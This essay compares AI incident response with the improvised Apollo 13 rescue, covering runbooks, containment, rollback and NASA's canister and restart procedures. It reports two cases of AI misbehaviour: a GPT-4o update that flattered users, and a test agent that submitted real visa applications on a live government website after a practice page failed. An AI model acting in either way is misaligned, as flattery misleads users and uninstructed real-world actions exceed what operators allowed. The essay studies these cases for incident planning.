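# Runbooks and improvisation in AI incident response: what the Apollo 13 case shows

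## What runbooks are and how AI developers respond to incidents

In April 1970 an oxygen tank exploded aboard Apollo 13, an American spacecraft on its way to the Moon. Engineers devised new procedures for the damaged craft, tested them on Earth and radioed them to the crew, and all three astronauts came home. The case raises the question of whether instructions written in advance are enough for AI developers when a system already in public use fails in a way nobody foresaw, or whether developers should also maintain the people, tools and practice needed to work out new ones.

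### The basic terms

An incident is an event in which a system causes or threatens harm and someone must act faster than the normal repair process allows. A spelling mistake in a chatbot's menu can wait for the next scheduled update, but the developer must act sooner if the chatbot is telling people to stop taking their heart medicine.

Official definitions are narrower. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also known as SP 800-61 Revision 3. It uses the definition in a 2014 federal law, which covers events that endanger the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information without lawful authority, and events that break or threaten to break laws or security rules. A model that gives dangerous advice while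 every server runs normally and nobody has broken in fits that definition badly. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), adds a category for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. An incident in this category occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises the limits or oversight its operator has set. Bad advice in a chat would mostly fall outside that category too.

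A runbook is a procedure, written before an incident, that lists the steps responders should take, in order. Security staff often call much the same thing a "playbook". A runbook usually opens with a trigger, a preset condition that obliges responders to take a stated action. An alert goes to the on-call responder, the staff member assigned to receive and act on alerts at that time. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, an early framework for restricting or withdrawing released AI models, see a use for automatic triggers where a failure moves faster than people can, and would keep manual ones for cases that the preset thresholds miss or that need careful thought. Teams rehearse their runbooks in drills, either by talking through them at a table or by carrying them out on real or simulated systems.

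Containment means stopping an incident from spreading, whether or not anyone knows its cause. Rollback means returning a system to an earlier version known to work.

Improvisation means devising a new procedure, or substantially changing an old one, during an incident. The term here includes careful work as well as the haste and guesswork it suggests in everyday speech. For example, a team that spends two days designing a fix and trying it on a test replica (a copy or simulator of the real system) is improvising. An organisation's capacity to improvise consists of the staff, knowledge, tools, authority and practice that let it devise and check new procedures quickly.

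### The stages of a response

NIST's previous guide, from 2012, described incident response as a cycle of preparation, detection, containment and recovery, and review. Nelson and colleagues write that incidents were fairly rare then and a response usually took a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months. Their revision treats preparation as ongoing work that surrounds the response, and it calls for teams to share lessons as soon as they find them. The response still follows a recognisable order, in which responders detect, assess, contain, repair, restore and review.

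OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists automated monitoring, employee reports, user feedback, and notice from regulators or the press as ways to detect incidents. Responders then assess the incident by confirming that it is real, estimating its severity and spread, and deciding how fast to act. Nelson and colleagues call prioritizing incidents perhaps the most critical decision in the process, and they advise against handling incidents in order of arrival.

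Responders can contain an incident before they have diagnosed it. Nelson and colleagues suggest that they consider how long each containment measure should last: some hours for an emergency workaround, up to two weeks for a temporary one, or permanently for a lasting solution. They favour automating some of these actions, as long as staff can still choose and carry out others by hand. For AI agents, *SoK* (2026), a survey of how attackers can exploit them, gives a more specific sequence: revoke the agent's credentials, block its outgoing network traffic, freeze its task queue, and take a snapshot of its working environment. Investigators will want the conversation history and the agent's stored memory from that snapshot. Responders learn more if they leave a system running to study it, but this also gives the incident time to grow.

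Repair, which NIST calls eradication, removes the cause of the incident. Before restoring service, responders check that the backup is sound, and afterwards they monitor the system to see whether the repair lasts. In the review, they write down what happened, what they did and what they would change. For AI systems, the agent survey adds that developers should turn each incident into tests that later versions must pass.

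The 2025 guidance gives much less detail on how to do any of this, because Nelson and colleagues no longer think a single fixed document can hold technical details that change so often and differ so much between organisations. They also say it is impossible to have detailed procedures for every situation. They recommend writing procedures for the most common types of incident, plus a few for processes that staff might need in an emergency, such as redeploying the organisation's main login system.

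### What a developer can change in a released system

A developer keeps control of a model after release if it runs the model on its own servers, but gives most of that control away if it lets others download the model. O'Brien and colleagues exclude downloadable models from their framework because the restrictions they discuss would be largely unenforceable.

A hosted AI product has several parts that staff can alter separately. The model is a large file of numbers set by training. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Filters are separate programs that check the model's inputs or outputs. Tools are programs the model can operate, and credentials are the keys that give it access to them. The speeds below for the first two methods are based on one OpenAI incident, and the others are rough estimates based on how each mechanism works.

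| Means | Rough speed | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier model | About a day on a very large service | Faults that the earlier model shares |
| Edit the system prompt | Hours, including time to write and check new wording | Habits from training that are strong enough to override the instruction |
| Add or tighten a filter | Minutes to change a setting, days or more to build a new filter | Harmful answers that look harmless |
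| Remove a tool or credential | Seconds to minutes | Actions the model has already taken, and anything it does through text alone |
| Limit usage | Minutes | The fault itself, which now does its harm more slowly or to fewer people |
| Shut down | Seconds to minutes after the decision | The cause, and the needs of people who relied on the service |

The OpenAI incident began in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff had concluded by the Sunday after release that something was wrong. They edited the system prompt late that night and started restoring the previous model on Monday. The rollback took around 24 hours because staff wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Willison (2025), a software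 developer, compared leaked copies of the prompt from before and after the edit and found that the old one had instructed the model to "adapt to the user's tone and preference". Staff can delete such an instruction quickly, but deleting it doesn't undo the training that had made the model so agreeable, which is why they also rolled back the model.

O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. Those times count from release, so they probably reflect how long it took to notice a problem and decide to act more than how long the shutdown itself took. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, though it covers OpenAI's research workloads and not its public products.

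Tay and Galactica were also easy to withdraw, since hardly anyone had built anything on them. When other companies' products depend on a model, shutting it down breaks those products, and in some industries people could die as a result. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to arrange fallbacks beforehand, such as a less capable model or a human operator. They also suggest a list of approved customers, such as emergency services, who would keep access when everyone else loses it.

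### An invented runbook

Suppose a company runs a general chat assistant and has written the following runbook for dangerous medical advice.

1. Start when staff confirm three answers within one hour that could injure a person who followed them. The on-call responder takes charge.
2. Save the conversations, together with the model version, system prompt and filter settings behind each.
3. Send each saved question to the live system 50 times. Record how often the dangerous answer comes back.
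4. Set the medical filter to its strictest level and repeat step 3. If dangerous answers still get through, switch off medical answers altogether.
5. Check the log of changes for the past seven days. If the trouble began with a new model, restore the old one. If it began with a prompt edit, restore the old prompt. If it began with a new tool or data source, disconnect it. If nothing matches, call the head of the model team. *(If the cause is new, the runbook stops helping here.)*
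6. Repeat step 3 with the filter back at its normal level. If the dangerous answers have gone, watch the system for 24 hours.
7. Write a review within ten working days, and add the saved questions to the tests for every future model.

The first four steps work without any theory of what went wrong, but step 5 covers only the causes that the writers had thought of. Suppose a popular video has taught people to paste in laboratory results in a layout that leads the model to misread the units. The company has changed nothing all week, so the change log is empty and there is no earlier version worth restoring. The head of the model team gets a call, but the runbook has no instructions for this problem. The strict filter can stay on in the meantime, but not for long, because it also blocks many good answers.

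Real runbooks can be terser than this. The incident playbook in *AI Sandbox* (2026), a technical report on a shared AI platform, has four short entries. Its containment entry lists isolating a customer or project, revoking keys, rolling back software images, quarantining malicious files and blocking exports of affected data or models. Most of those actions suit a break-in better than a change in how a model behaves. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, criticises current responses to AI incidents as "fragmented and sometimes improvised" and calls for standard playbooks that suit the different roles of providers, deployers and regulators.

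### Why AI failures are hard to list in advance

A language model usually picks each word, or piece of a word, by weighted chance. The same question can therefore get a safe answer on one run and a dangerous one on the next, so testing can miss rare faults. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 conversations, testers who run 10,000 conversations have about a 90% chance of never seeing it. If the public then has 100 million conversations with the model a day, the fault will appear about 1,000 times a day. Chance also makes faults harder to diagnose. Even the 50 repeats in the invented runbook would miss a fault that occurs in one run in a hundred about 60% of the time.

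Developers don't write a model's behaviour line by line. An engineer can search a faulty payroll program for the instruction that causes the error, but a model learns its habits in training. Developers steer that training with reward signals, which are scores that make some kinds of answer more likely and others less so, and these signals interact. When OpenAI tested the components of its April 2025 update separately, each looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model into flattery, partly because a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings weakened the main signal that had held flattery in check. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, makes the related point that safety arguments for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, partly because new complexity emerges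 at each level of capability.

Users and agents also create new situations after release. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises the number of requests customers may send per hour, a change that looks purely commercial. The higher limit makes it practical for the first time to run the model as an agent for long stretches, and somebody soon uses such agents to destabilise a small country's government. Agents can also produce surprises on their own. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts a case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice page did not load, so the model went to the State Department's live website and sent in the real form. In May and August the department received 20 unfinished visa applications this way, and it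 processed none of them. A runbook writer might well have planned for the practice page failing to load, but probably not for the model sending in real applications as a result.

The difference between AI failures and ordinary network failures is a matter of degree. Ordinary computer networks also fail in ways that nobody has listed, as the NIST guidance says, and developers can list an AI failure once it has happened. For example, after April 2025 OpenAI began adding tests for flattery to its release process.

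### From full script to free invention

Incident responses differ in how much people decide in advance. In the most fully planned responses, software takes a fixed action when a trigger fires. For example, it may cut off an account that sends a known type of attack. Runbooks that a person follows step by step are almost as fully planned. So are symptom-based procedures, which responders choose by what they observe and can use before they know the cause.

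Towards the middle, responders have tools prepared in advance but no prescribed order for using them. O'Brien and colleagues describe their list of restrictions as a toolbox from which a developer chooses and combines tools according to the threat. Responders rely much more on their own judgement here, although every tool already exists and somebody has presumably tried it.

Responders are improvising once they substantially change a procedure to fit a case it was not written for. In the most extreme cases, they have no procedure to adapt and design one using whatever is available, as the Apollo 13 engineers did when they devised an adapter for the spacecraft's carbon dioxide filters.

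Responses to a single incident can fall at different points on this range. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o using a method that existed before the incident began. The Sunday-night prompt edit falls somewhat further along the range because, although the company could already change the prompt, staff still had to find wording that would make the model flatter users less.

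## How the Apollo 13 procedures were devised and tested

### The accident

Apollo 13 left Florida on April 11, 1970, carrying James Lovell, Jack Swigert and Fred Haise towards what would have been the third landing on the Moon. Their spacecraft had three parts. The crew rode in the command module, the only part that could survive the heat of returning to Earth. The service module behind it contained the main engine, two oxygen tanks and three fuel cells, which made electricity from oxygen and hydrogen. The lunar module, a separate craft docked to the command module's nose, was meant to take two of the three men down to the surface and back.

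Almost 56 hours into the flight, the crew switched on the fans that stirred one of the oxygen tanks. According to NASA's *Report of Apollo 13 Review Board*, the pressure in the tank began to climb 16 seconds later, and about a minute and a half after that the crew heard a bang. The tank had failed, a panel had blown off the side of the service module, and the shock had closed the valves that fed oxygen to two of the fuel cells. Both cells stopped within three minutes. The other tank was now leaking, so the last fuel cell would stop too once that tank was empty.

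At first, nobody understood what had happened. Some readings in Mission Control, in Houston, were so far off the scale that the controllers suspected faulty instruments. Then, 14 minutes after the bang, Lovell looked out and reported gas streaming into space. After about 45 minutes the controllers recognised that the crew might have to live in the lunar module. The crew began powering it up an hour later, when the last fuel cell had about 15 minutes left. After another hour they shut the command module down completely. Its three batteries were its only power source for reentry, and the crew had already used some of their charge.

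From then on, few things had to happen within minutes. The spacecraft was stable, and the trip home would take another three and a half days. According to NASA's *Apollo 13 Mission Report* (1970), the lunar module would normally have supported its crew for 44 hours and now had to last 83. It had plenty of oxygen, and it had enough battery power and cooling water if the crew switched off nearly everything. The carbon dioxide the crew breathed out was a harder problem.

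### Why the carbon dioxide built up

Both craft cleaned their air by blowing it through canisters of lithium hydroxide, a chemical that absorbs carbon dioxide until it is used up. NASA rated the two canisters installed in the lunar module at 41 and about 18 person-hours. Together, they would last about 30 hours for a crew of two, but less than 20 hours for three.

Controllers made the pair last about 35 hours by letting carbon dioxide build up in the lunar module. They tracked the pressure exerted by the carbon dioxide alone, which reached 14.9 millimetres of mercury, compared with about 0.3 in ordinary outdoor air.

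Dür and Jones (2012) note in *Building an Apollo 13 LiOH Canister Adapter* that the lunar module's additional canisters were in a storage bay that the crew couldn't reach. The command module had plenty of canisters, but they didn't fit the lunar module. Different contractors had built the two craft, and Goodman (2009) writes in *Apollo 13 Guidance, Navigation, and Control Challenges* that the command module therefore took square canisters and the lunar module round ones.

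Ed Smylie ran the NASA division responsible for crew equipment. Pearlman (2025), in *NASA engineer Ed Smylie, who led carbon dioxide fix on Apollo 13*, recounts that Smylie foresaw the carbon dioxide problem at about one in the morning, four hours after the explosion. His first idea was to leave the command module's own air cleaner running and pipe the clean air to the lunar module through hoses. That would have worked, but it would have drained the batteries the crew needed for re-entry. The alternative was to connect the square canisters to the lunar module's air system.

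### The design and the chamber test

According to its final report, *Apollo 13 LiOH Canister Test*, Smylie's division needed a connection that worked, used only materials the crew had on board, and was simple enough for controllers to describe by radio without being misunderstood. The last requirement was restrictive because Mission Control could not send the crew a picture, as Space Center Houston's *Apollo 13 Infographic* notes. The engineers also wanted to finish testing early enough to develop an alternative if the design failed.

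Their solution used an existing lunar module fan that drew air through hoses normally connected to the astronauts' suits. The engineers put a plastic bag over one end of a square canister, sealed it with tape and fed a hose into the bag. Cabin air then had to pass through the canister to reach the hose. A bent piece of card kept the suction from pulling the bag flat against the canister's openings.

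The engineers needed real command module canisters to test the design properly. Smylie located some at the Kennedy Space Center, and a contractor chartered a plane that brought them to Houston the same afternoon. By Smylie's later count, about 60 people took part in the work.

The engineers ran the test in a chamber 11 feet across, which stood in for the lunar module's cabin. They connected one canister to the commander's hose and another to the lunar module pilot's, and ran both hoses to an air system of the type used in flight. They then lowered the air pressure to the level at 27,000 feet. Nobody was inside, so they injected carbon dioxide at a measured rate to simulate the crew's breathing.

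The first readings showed a pressure difference across the commander's canister of only 0.3 inch of water (the pressure exerted by a layer of water that deep), which was too low. Air could slip through a bypass hole in the middle of each canister without touching the lithium hydroxide. The engineers returned the chamber to normal pressure, stuffed each hole with part of a sock from an astronaut's water-cooled undergarment, and covered it with a piece cut from the cover of a flight manual. When they lowered the pressure again, the difference across each canister rose to about 0.8 inch, enough to ensure an adequate flow through the chemical.

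The engineers began by injecting 1,100 cubic centimetres of carbon dioxide a minute. After 144 minutes they raised this to 2,000 to simulate the worst case and get an answer sooner. Data from the spacecraft later showed that the three men were producing about 1,100, so for most of the test the load on the canisters was nearly twice the actual one. The engineers plotted readings every ten minutes and stopped about an hour after the canisters were saturated, with carbon dioxide in the chamber at roughly 6 millimetres of mercury. At that rate of use, the command module's supply of canisters would be more than enough for the trip home.

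This phase of the test gave the engineers good evidence about the chemistry and the air flow, but not about whether three cold, tired men could build the same device from a spoken description.

### Reading the instructions to the crew

Joseph Kerwin, an astronaut working in Mission Control, began reading the crew the list of materials about 90 hours and 9 minutes into the flight, just over 34 hours after the accident. Lovell had expected someone to copy the procedure down, but Kerwin suggested that the crew collect the materials and let him talk them through the work, which he thought would be easier. He asked for two command module canisters, a roll of grey tape, two of the water-cooled undergarments (for their plastic bags) and a stiff card from the lunar module's checklists.

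The transcript in Dür and Jones shows the order of the work on each canister:

1. Cut open the two plastic bags around an undergarment. Use the inner one, and keep the outer one in case the inner one tears.
2. Wrap two belts of tape tightly around the canister, sticky side out.
3. Anchor the belts with narrower strips of tape running across the top and bottom, clear of the openings.
4. Bend the card into an arch over the top and tape it down.
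5. Plug the bypass hole in the bottom.
6. Pull the bag over the arch and the canister, press it against the sticky belts, and tape around the outside. Trim the loose plastic and secure the bag with four more strips.
7. Separate the red air hose from the blue one beside it. Cut a slit in a corner of the bag, push the red hose in as far as the middle of the canister, and tape the gap shut.

*Day 4, part 4* (Woods, Kemppanen and colleagues, 2020), an annotated transcript of that part of the flight, explains that the second step was needed because tape didn't stick well to the canisters' Teflon coating. The engineers discovered this while making their prototype; someone working only from drawings could easily have missed it. With the belts facing outwards, the later pieces of tape had something to grip.

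Kerwin reached the fifth step before he realised he had forgotten to ask for something to plug the hole. He suggested a wet wipe, a piece of sock or some crumpled tape, and Swigert cut a piece off a towel. The engineers seem to have added the plug partway through the chamber test, which may be why it was missing from the list.

Kerwin also didn't say which way the anchoring strips should face, so Swigert asked. Swigert repeated many of the instructions in his own words before carrying them out, and once this exposed a confusion about which sides of the arch Kerwin meant. When Swigert had finished, he reported that the arch was too small for the hose to point downwards as intended, so the hose was lying on its side. Both men thought it would still work. Kerwin then remembered that he had left out a step, taping over the plug so that it couldn't fall out.

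The first adapter took about 48 minutes to build, not counting the time spent finding the materials. The ground team then delayed using it to get as much use as possible from the lunar module's own canister. The carbon dioxide reading with that canister was 4.7 millimetres of mercury, and they planned to switch over at 7.6. The crew built the second adapter in the meantime.

The adapters were running by about 94 hours into the flight, roughly 38 hours after the accident. Carbon dioxide fell quickly, from 15 to 0.2 millimetres of mercury according to NASA's canister test report, or from 8 to 0.1 according to its review board. The board's starting figure fits better with the plan to switch over at 7.6. The figure of 15 is probably the peak from several hours earlier, when the crew were still using the lunar module's first canister. Both final figures are close to the level in outdoor air.

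The engineers kept testing after the device was in use. On April 16 they began a second phase, this time injecting carbon dioxide at the crew's measured rate of 1,100 cubic centimetres a minute. They mainly wanted to work out when the crew would need to change canisters, so that the spacecraft would not have to use power to transmit readings to the ground. They also tried a simpler way to change canisters, taping a fresh one to each used one so that nobody had to rebuild the adapter.

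In the chamber, these double canisters lasted about 35 hours. The crew stacked theirs after about 20 hours of use, when the reading had risen to 1.8 millimetres and about 29 hours of flight remained. The reading stayed below 2 millimetres for the rest of the trip.

### Restarting the command module

Smylie thought the adapter got too much credit. The Spokesman-Review quotes him as saying that "a mechanical engineering sophomore in college could have come up with it". According to Pearlman, Smylie told a NASA historian in 1999 that the adapter became famous because everybody could understand a filter, while nobody really understood the harder work other teams were doing.

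One of the harder tasks was restarting the command module. No crew had ever restarted one after a complete shutdown in space, and no checklist existed for it. On a normal flight, the command module relies entirely on its own resources for only about the last 15 minutes before re-entry. This time it would have to do so for about an hour, after a restart that would itself use battery power.

Each of the command module's three batteries could hold 40 amp-hours of charge. One amp-hour is the charge delivered by a current of one ampere flowing for one hour. One battery had lost about half its charge in the confusion after the accident, and the three together had about 99 amp-hours left.

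Controllers had a first draft of the restart within 12 hours of moving the crew into the lunar module. Under this draft, the crew would begin two hours before re-entry and use 98 amp-hours, nearly all the charge in the batteries. Specialists from other parts of the operation reviewed it and found that the crew would probably have to rush and would have little or no spare time if something went wrong. A slower schedule would need at least 115 amp-hours, more than the batteries contained.

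The lunar module had spare power, so controllers decided to use some of it to recharge the command module's batteries. They wrote four typewritten pages of notes and switch positions for sending electricity through the cable between the two craft. Charging began about 112 hours into the flight, early enough to show that it could be done before the rest of the plan depended on it. It took about 15 hours and was inefficient. By the figures in NASA's mission report, the lunar module supplied about 7 amperes throughout, or roughly 105 amp-hours, to add about 19 amp-hours to the batteries. That still raised their total to 118 amp-hours, just above what the longer schedule required.

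NASA took one of its four teams of flight controllers, the White Team, off the shift rotation so that it could concentrate on writing the restart schedule. The other three teams monitored the spacecraft. The White Team led the work, and all the groups in Houston that would normally help prepare procedures before a flight joined in. The work took about two days.

Part of that work was finding out what condition the command module was in. So much had happened in the first hours that neither the crew nor the controllers knew how all its switches were set. Controllers therefore listed the correct position of every switch, circuit breaker and handle, based on the settings for launch, and the crew worked through the list. One of the two main electrical circuits had been dead since the accident and might have contained a short circuit, but a 12-step test using one of the batteries then showed that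 it was sound.

### How the power budget shaped the order

The White Team wanted to keep the lunar module attached for as long as possible, because using it for power and steering would save the command module's batteries and fuel. The main steps were roughly as follows.

| Time before re-entry | Step | What the crew relied on |
|---|---|---|
| 6½ hours | Begin powering up the command module | The lunar module for one main circuit, a battery for the other |
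| 5 hours | Make the last course correction | The lunar module's thrusters |
| 4½ hours | Release the service module | The lunar module's thrusters |
| 2½ hours | Switch on and align the command module's guidance platform | The lunar module's own platform, then sightings of stars |
| About 1 hour | Release the lunar module | Air pressure in the tunnel between the two craft |
| 0 | Enter the atmosphere | The command module's three batteries |

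Each of these steps raised its own problems. On a normal flight, for example, the service module backs away by firing its own thrusters after the crew release it. On Apollo 13, its fuel cells were dead, so it had no electricity to keep the thrusters firing. The crew instead used the lunar module's thrusters to push all three craft gently forwards, released the service module, and then reversed. The service module drifted ahead at about half a foot per second. NASA's review board compared this to the way a railway engine gets rid of the wagon at the end of a train.

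The plan also included a graph of the current the batteries should supply at each point in the restart, so controllers could compare it with the actual current and see whether the crew were using too much.

### Rehearsing the restart

Astronauts from the backup crew tried out the procedures in spacecraft simulators in Houston and Florida to check whether the steps were practical, safe and complete. They also measured how long the steps took, since desk estimates would have been a poor basis for scheduling them. Timing mattered more than on a normal flight because the crew might not finish before re-entry if they fell behind, but might run the batteries down if they started early.

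A smaller group had already worked in much the same way on a course correction due at 105 hours. No procedure on board suited the situation, so off-duty controllers and members of the backup crew settled the method in two long meetings. Some of them turned it into a checklist, and backup astronauts ran it in the Houston simulators, which led to minor changes. After the controllers on duty had reviewed the checklist, Mission Control read it to the crew about five hours before they needed it.

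The crew had longer to prepare for the restart. Controllers read them the finished plan at about 120 hours into the flight, which gave them most of a day to study and rehearse it. The men were too cold to rest, so controllers let them power up the lunar module about three hours early to warm the cabin. The power budget held, with 29 amp-hours left across the three batteries at landing. One battery ran out after the main parachutes had opened, as the White Team had predicted.

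### What a chamber could show and what a simulator could show

The chamber and the simulators were both test replicas, but engineers learned different things from them. The chamber test used real canisters, a real fan and real carbon dioxide, so it could reveal factors missing from the calculations, and it needed no astronauts. Engineers also physically tested a method that used the tanks from the moonwalkers' backpacks to move water from the command module's waste tank into the lunar module's cooling system. The crew never needed the method, but Mission Control had it ready.

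By rehearsing the procedures in simulators, people could find steps in the wrong place, unclear instructions, and tasks that took ten minutes when the plan allowed five. They could learn much less about the physical condition of the damaged spacecraft, because a simulator reproduces only what its builders and operators have put into it.

The cold raised one such question. With its power off, the command module had cooled well below the temperatures its designers expected, and engineers began to doubt whether the batteries could drive the motorised switches that connected them to the main circuits. They couldn't predict how cold the battery compartment would get or prove that there would be a problem, so they decided not to rely on the switches. At 94 hours, two days before the restart, they had the crew close the switches and leave them closed. From then on the crew connected and disconnected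 the batteries with hand-operated circuit breakers.

Simulator tests also failed to reveal a flaw in the sequence for starting the lunar module's guidance system, because operators were limited in how they could set up the starting conditions. Before the last course correction, the crew saw readings that suggested a faulty computer. The computer was fine, but nobody could be sure of that at the time, so the crew steered by hand, as originally planned.

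## How much of the Apollo 13 response had been prepared, and what went wrong

Ken Mattingly, who helped on the ground during the emergency, said that the people in Houston knew the hardware thoroughly and had already built something very similar to the carbon dioxide adapter in training. In Popular Science's *An Insider Account Of The Hack That Saved Apollo 13*, he called the scene in the 1995 film *Apollo 13* where engineers invent the adapter from scratch misleading. Mattingly had trained as the flight's command module pilot, but NASA replaced him with Swigert the day before launch because he might have caught German measles.

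### What crews and controllers had practised

Before each flight, astronauts and flight controllers rehearsed parts of the flight plan together in simulators. Simulation supervisors introduced faults that nobody had planned for, to test the emergency procedures and see what people did when those procedures failed. Everyone then reviewed the exercise. The exercises also helped NASA choose its controllers, since those who never became confident enough to make decisions on the spot usually left within a year.

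By Mattingly's account, one such exercise, for Apollo 9 or Apollo 10 (he wasn't sure which), began with contaminated air in the command module. The crew moved into the lunar module so they could empty the command module of air, refill it and go back. They also taped a plastic bag around an air-cleaning canister and connected it to a suit hose. Everyone thought the problem was far-fetched, but somebody remembered it after the explosion.

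*Failure is not an option!*, Barron's 2020 talk for engineers who keep large online services running, has the slogan "It's not improvisation if you've prepared for it!" His table matches most of the rescue to earlier practice. NASA had tried using the lunar module as a lifeboat in Apollo 10 and navigating without the computer in Gemini, the programme before Apollo. It had tried manoeuvring without the computer and fixing the carbon dioxide scrubbers in Apollo 8. Only the restart of the command module has the entry "Never before".

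Barron and Mattingly disagree about when the canister exercise took place. Apollo 8 flew without a lunar module, so training for it is unlikely to have involved moving the crew into one. The two men may have different exercises in mind, or one of them may have the wrong flight. *Apollo 13*, a University of Brighton study by Francis and Tsekouras (2020), quotes a BBC documentary that contradicts both men. Its presenter, Kevin Fong, says NASA had no plans for the canister problem and calls the solution "pure improvisation".

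NASA's test records suggest that the solution was partly prepared. If a finished procedure had survived from training, the engineers would presumably have known to plug the bypass hole in each canister before the chamber test. Smylie also started with a different idea. Training probably left people with the idea of putting a bag around a canister, but they still had to turn it into a working device that a crew could build from spoken instructions. That was still improvisation, although Barron uses the word more narrowly to mean acting without preparation.

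### The lifeboat plan

Erickson (2020), in *Apollo 13's Lifeboat Fifty Years On*, traces the lifeboat idea to a planning task force that NASA set up in January 1964 to find ways to make the missions safer. The planners imagined failures of the command and service modules on the way to the Moon. They realised that in several cases the crew could get home using the lunar module's engine, guidance and life support, provided it carried 10 to 15 per cent more oxygen, water and electrical power than a landing required. The lunar module had not yet been built, so its manufacturer, Grumman, designed it with bigger tanks. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later wrote software that let the lunar module's autopilot steer while pushing the two heavier modules.

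Yet Erickson quotes an account that neither crews nor ground teams had ever rehearsed the lifeboat role, and that nobody had written it into operational procedures. Erickson's grandfather, Joe Gavin, ran Grumman's lunar module programme, and Erickson says he isn't objective. His account makes Grumman look more far-sighted than NASA, so it needs checking against what NASA's people remember.

Francis and Tsekouras quote interviews by the journalist Stephen Cass, published in 2005, about a simulation before Apollo 10. The supervisors made the fuel cells fail at almost the same point in the flight as they later did on Apollo 13. The lunar module controllers were unprepared, and the simulated crew died. NASA dismissed the exercise as unrealistic because so many systems had failed at once.

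James Hannigan, who headed the lunar module branch, had his deputy form a team to write lifeboat procedures that would work even with a crippled command module. One member, Bob Legler, worked out how to send electricity from the lunar module back to the command module, although the connection wasn't designed for that. Controllers later used this method to recharge the command module's batteries on Apollo 13. Another engineer, Cynthia Wells, recalls in Oxford University Press' *Untold stories of the Apollo 13 engineers* that she once worked on a lifeboat study and that "everybody laughed at it".

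These accounts are partly compatible. Perhaps no crew had rehearsed a complete return in the lunar module, and the procedures that Hannigan's team wrote may never have entered the official flight documents. In that case, Barron's entry for Apollo 10 is true only in the sense that people had tried the lifeboat in simulation and lost the crew. But if Hannigan and Mattingly remember correctly, people had rehearsed at least part of such a return.

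Much of the evidence on both sides comes from people recalling, many years later, work they were proud of. Mission records can correct some details. For example, Erickson quotes a claim that nobody had ever tested whether the docking joint could withstand the lunar module pushing the command and service modules. But Goodman notes that in March 1969 the Apollo 9 crew fired the lunar module's main engine while docked, to test it as a backup for the service module's engine.

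### Old procedures in a new situation

Goodman concludes that procedures written before the flight made the rescue easier, but that many of them needed extensive changes. One that helped was a method for pointing the spacecraft before its later course corrections. Crews normally used stars to work out which way they were facing, but debris and escaping gas surrounded the craft, and the astronauts couldn't tell stars from glittering particles. Planners for Apollo 8 had devised an alternative, in which an astronaut lined up a sight with the boundary between day and night on the Earth and then checked the position of the Sun through a telescope. The Apollo 13 crew found it easy to use.

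Controllers also changed an existing emergency procedure for releasing the lunar module and used measurements from Apollo 10 to decide how much air to leave in the tunnel to push the two craft apart.

Other prepared procedures were useless or dangerous. The command module's computer had programs for navigating home without help from Earth, but the crew had shut it down. The crew also had figures on board for an emergency return that would have got them home about a day earlier. Controllers ruled this out because the crew would have had to discard the lunar module, which was keeping them alive, and fire the service module's main engine, which the explosion might have damaged. The procedure suited the emergencies its writers had planned for, but only people who understood what it relied on could see that it no longer applied.

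### Errors during the rescue

In the first hours, confusion about the state of the spacecraft and the current plan led some teams to work on false or poorly defined problems. John Aaron, an engineer who was at home after a long shift, later described a call from a colleague who thought faulty instruments were causing the strange readings. Aaron asked for the numbers one at a time. "You guys are wasting your time," he said, explaining that the spacecraft was failing. He thought being away from the control centre had helped him see this.

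Goodman describes several other mistakes and failed attempts:

- The lunar module's radio used the same frequency as a discarded rocket stage that was also heading for the Moon. Controllers first adapted an existing procedure to move the two signals apart, but this made the tracking data unusable. A second method worked. Investigators later found that the first would have worked too if staff had entered the right settings into a computer on the ground.
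- The crew tried to put the spacecraft into a slow roll so that the Sun would heat it evenly. They had never practised doing this by hand with the available displays, and they couldn't get the roll started properly. For a while they turned the craft by 90 degrees once an hour instead.
- Controllers told the crew that a release of helium from the lunar module would not push the spacecraft. It stopped a later roll and started the craft turning the other way, although this did no harm.
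- Mission Control asked the crew to stop dumping urine overboard for a while, because it obscured the stars and could disturb the craft's path. The crew thought the instruction applied to the rest of the flight.

The most serious error came in the last two hours. Before releasing the lunar module, the crew were supposed to roll the joined craft to 135 degrees, but they rolled it to 235. The lunar module would therefore leave on the north side of the command module's path instead of the south. The turn also brought the command module's guidance platform close to gimbal lock, after which it could not have measured the spacecraft's orientation until the crew realigned it.

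By the time Mission Control noticed the problem, the crew were installing the hatches. Controllers expected the two craft to be at least 4,000 feet apart when they reached the atmosphere, which they judged enough for a normal re-entry. They had little time left, so they didn't order a correction.

Goodman attributes such mistakes partly to long hours, poor rest and incomplete information, and recommends that additional experts check the inputs and results of any urgent analysis. Most of the errors on Apollo 13 did little damage because the plan left room for them or there was time to try something else. There isn't time during launch and re-entry, so Goodman thinks crews need scripted responses for those phases.

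### The improvised procedure that damaged the tank

The Apollo 13 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations, and Recommendations* attributes the explosion partly to an earlier improvisation. In March 1970, after a countdown rehearsal at the Kennedy Space Center, staff couldn't empty one of the oxygen tanks in the normal way, probably because a loose tube inside it was leaking gas. They devised a procedure that used the tank's heaters to help boil off the oxygen while they repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure. The heaters ran continuously for about eight hours on March 27 and 28, and staff used the procedure again, for a shorter time, on March 30.

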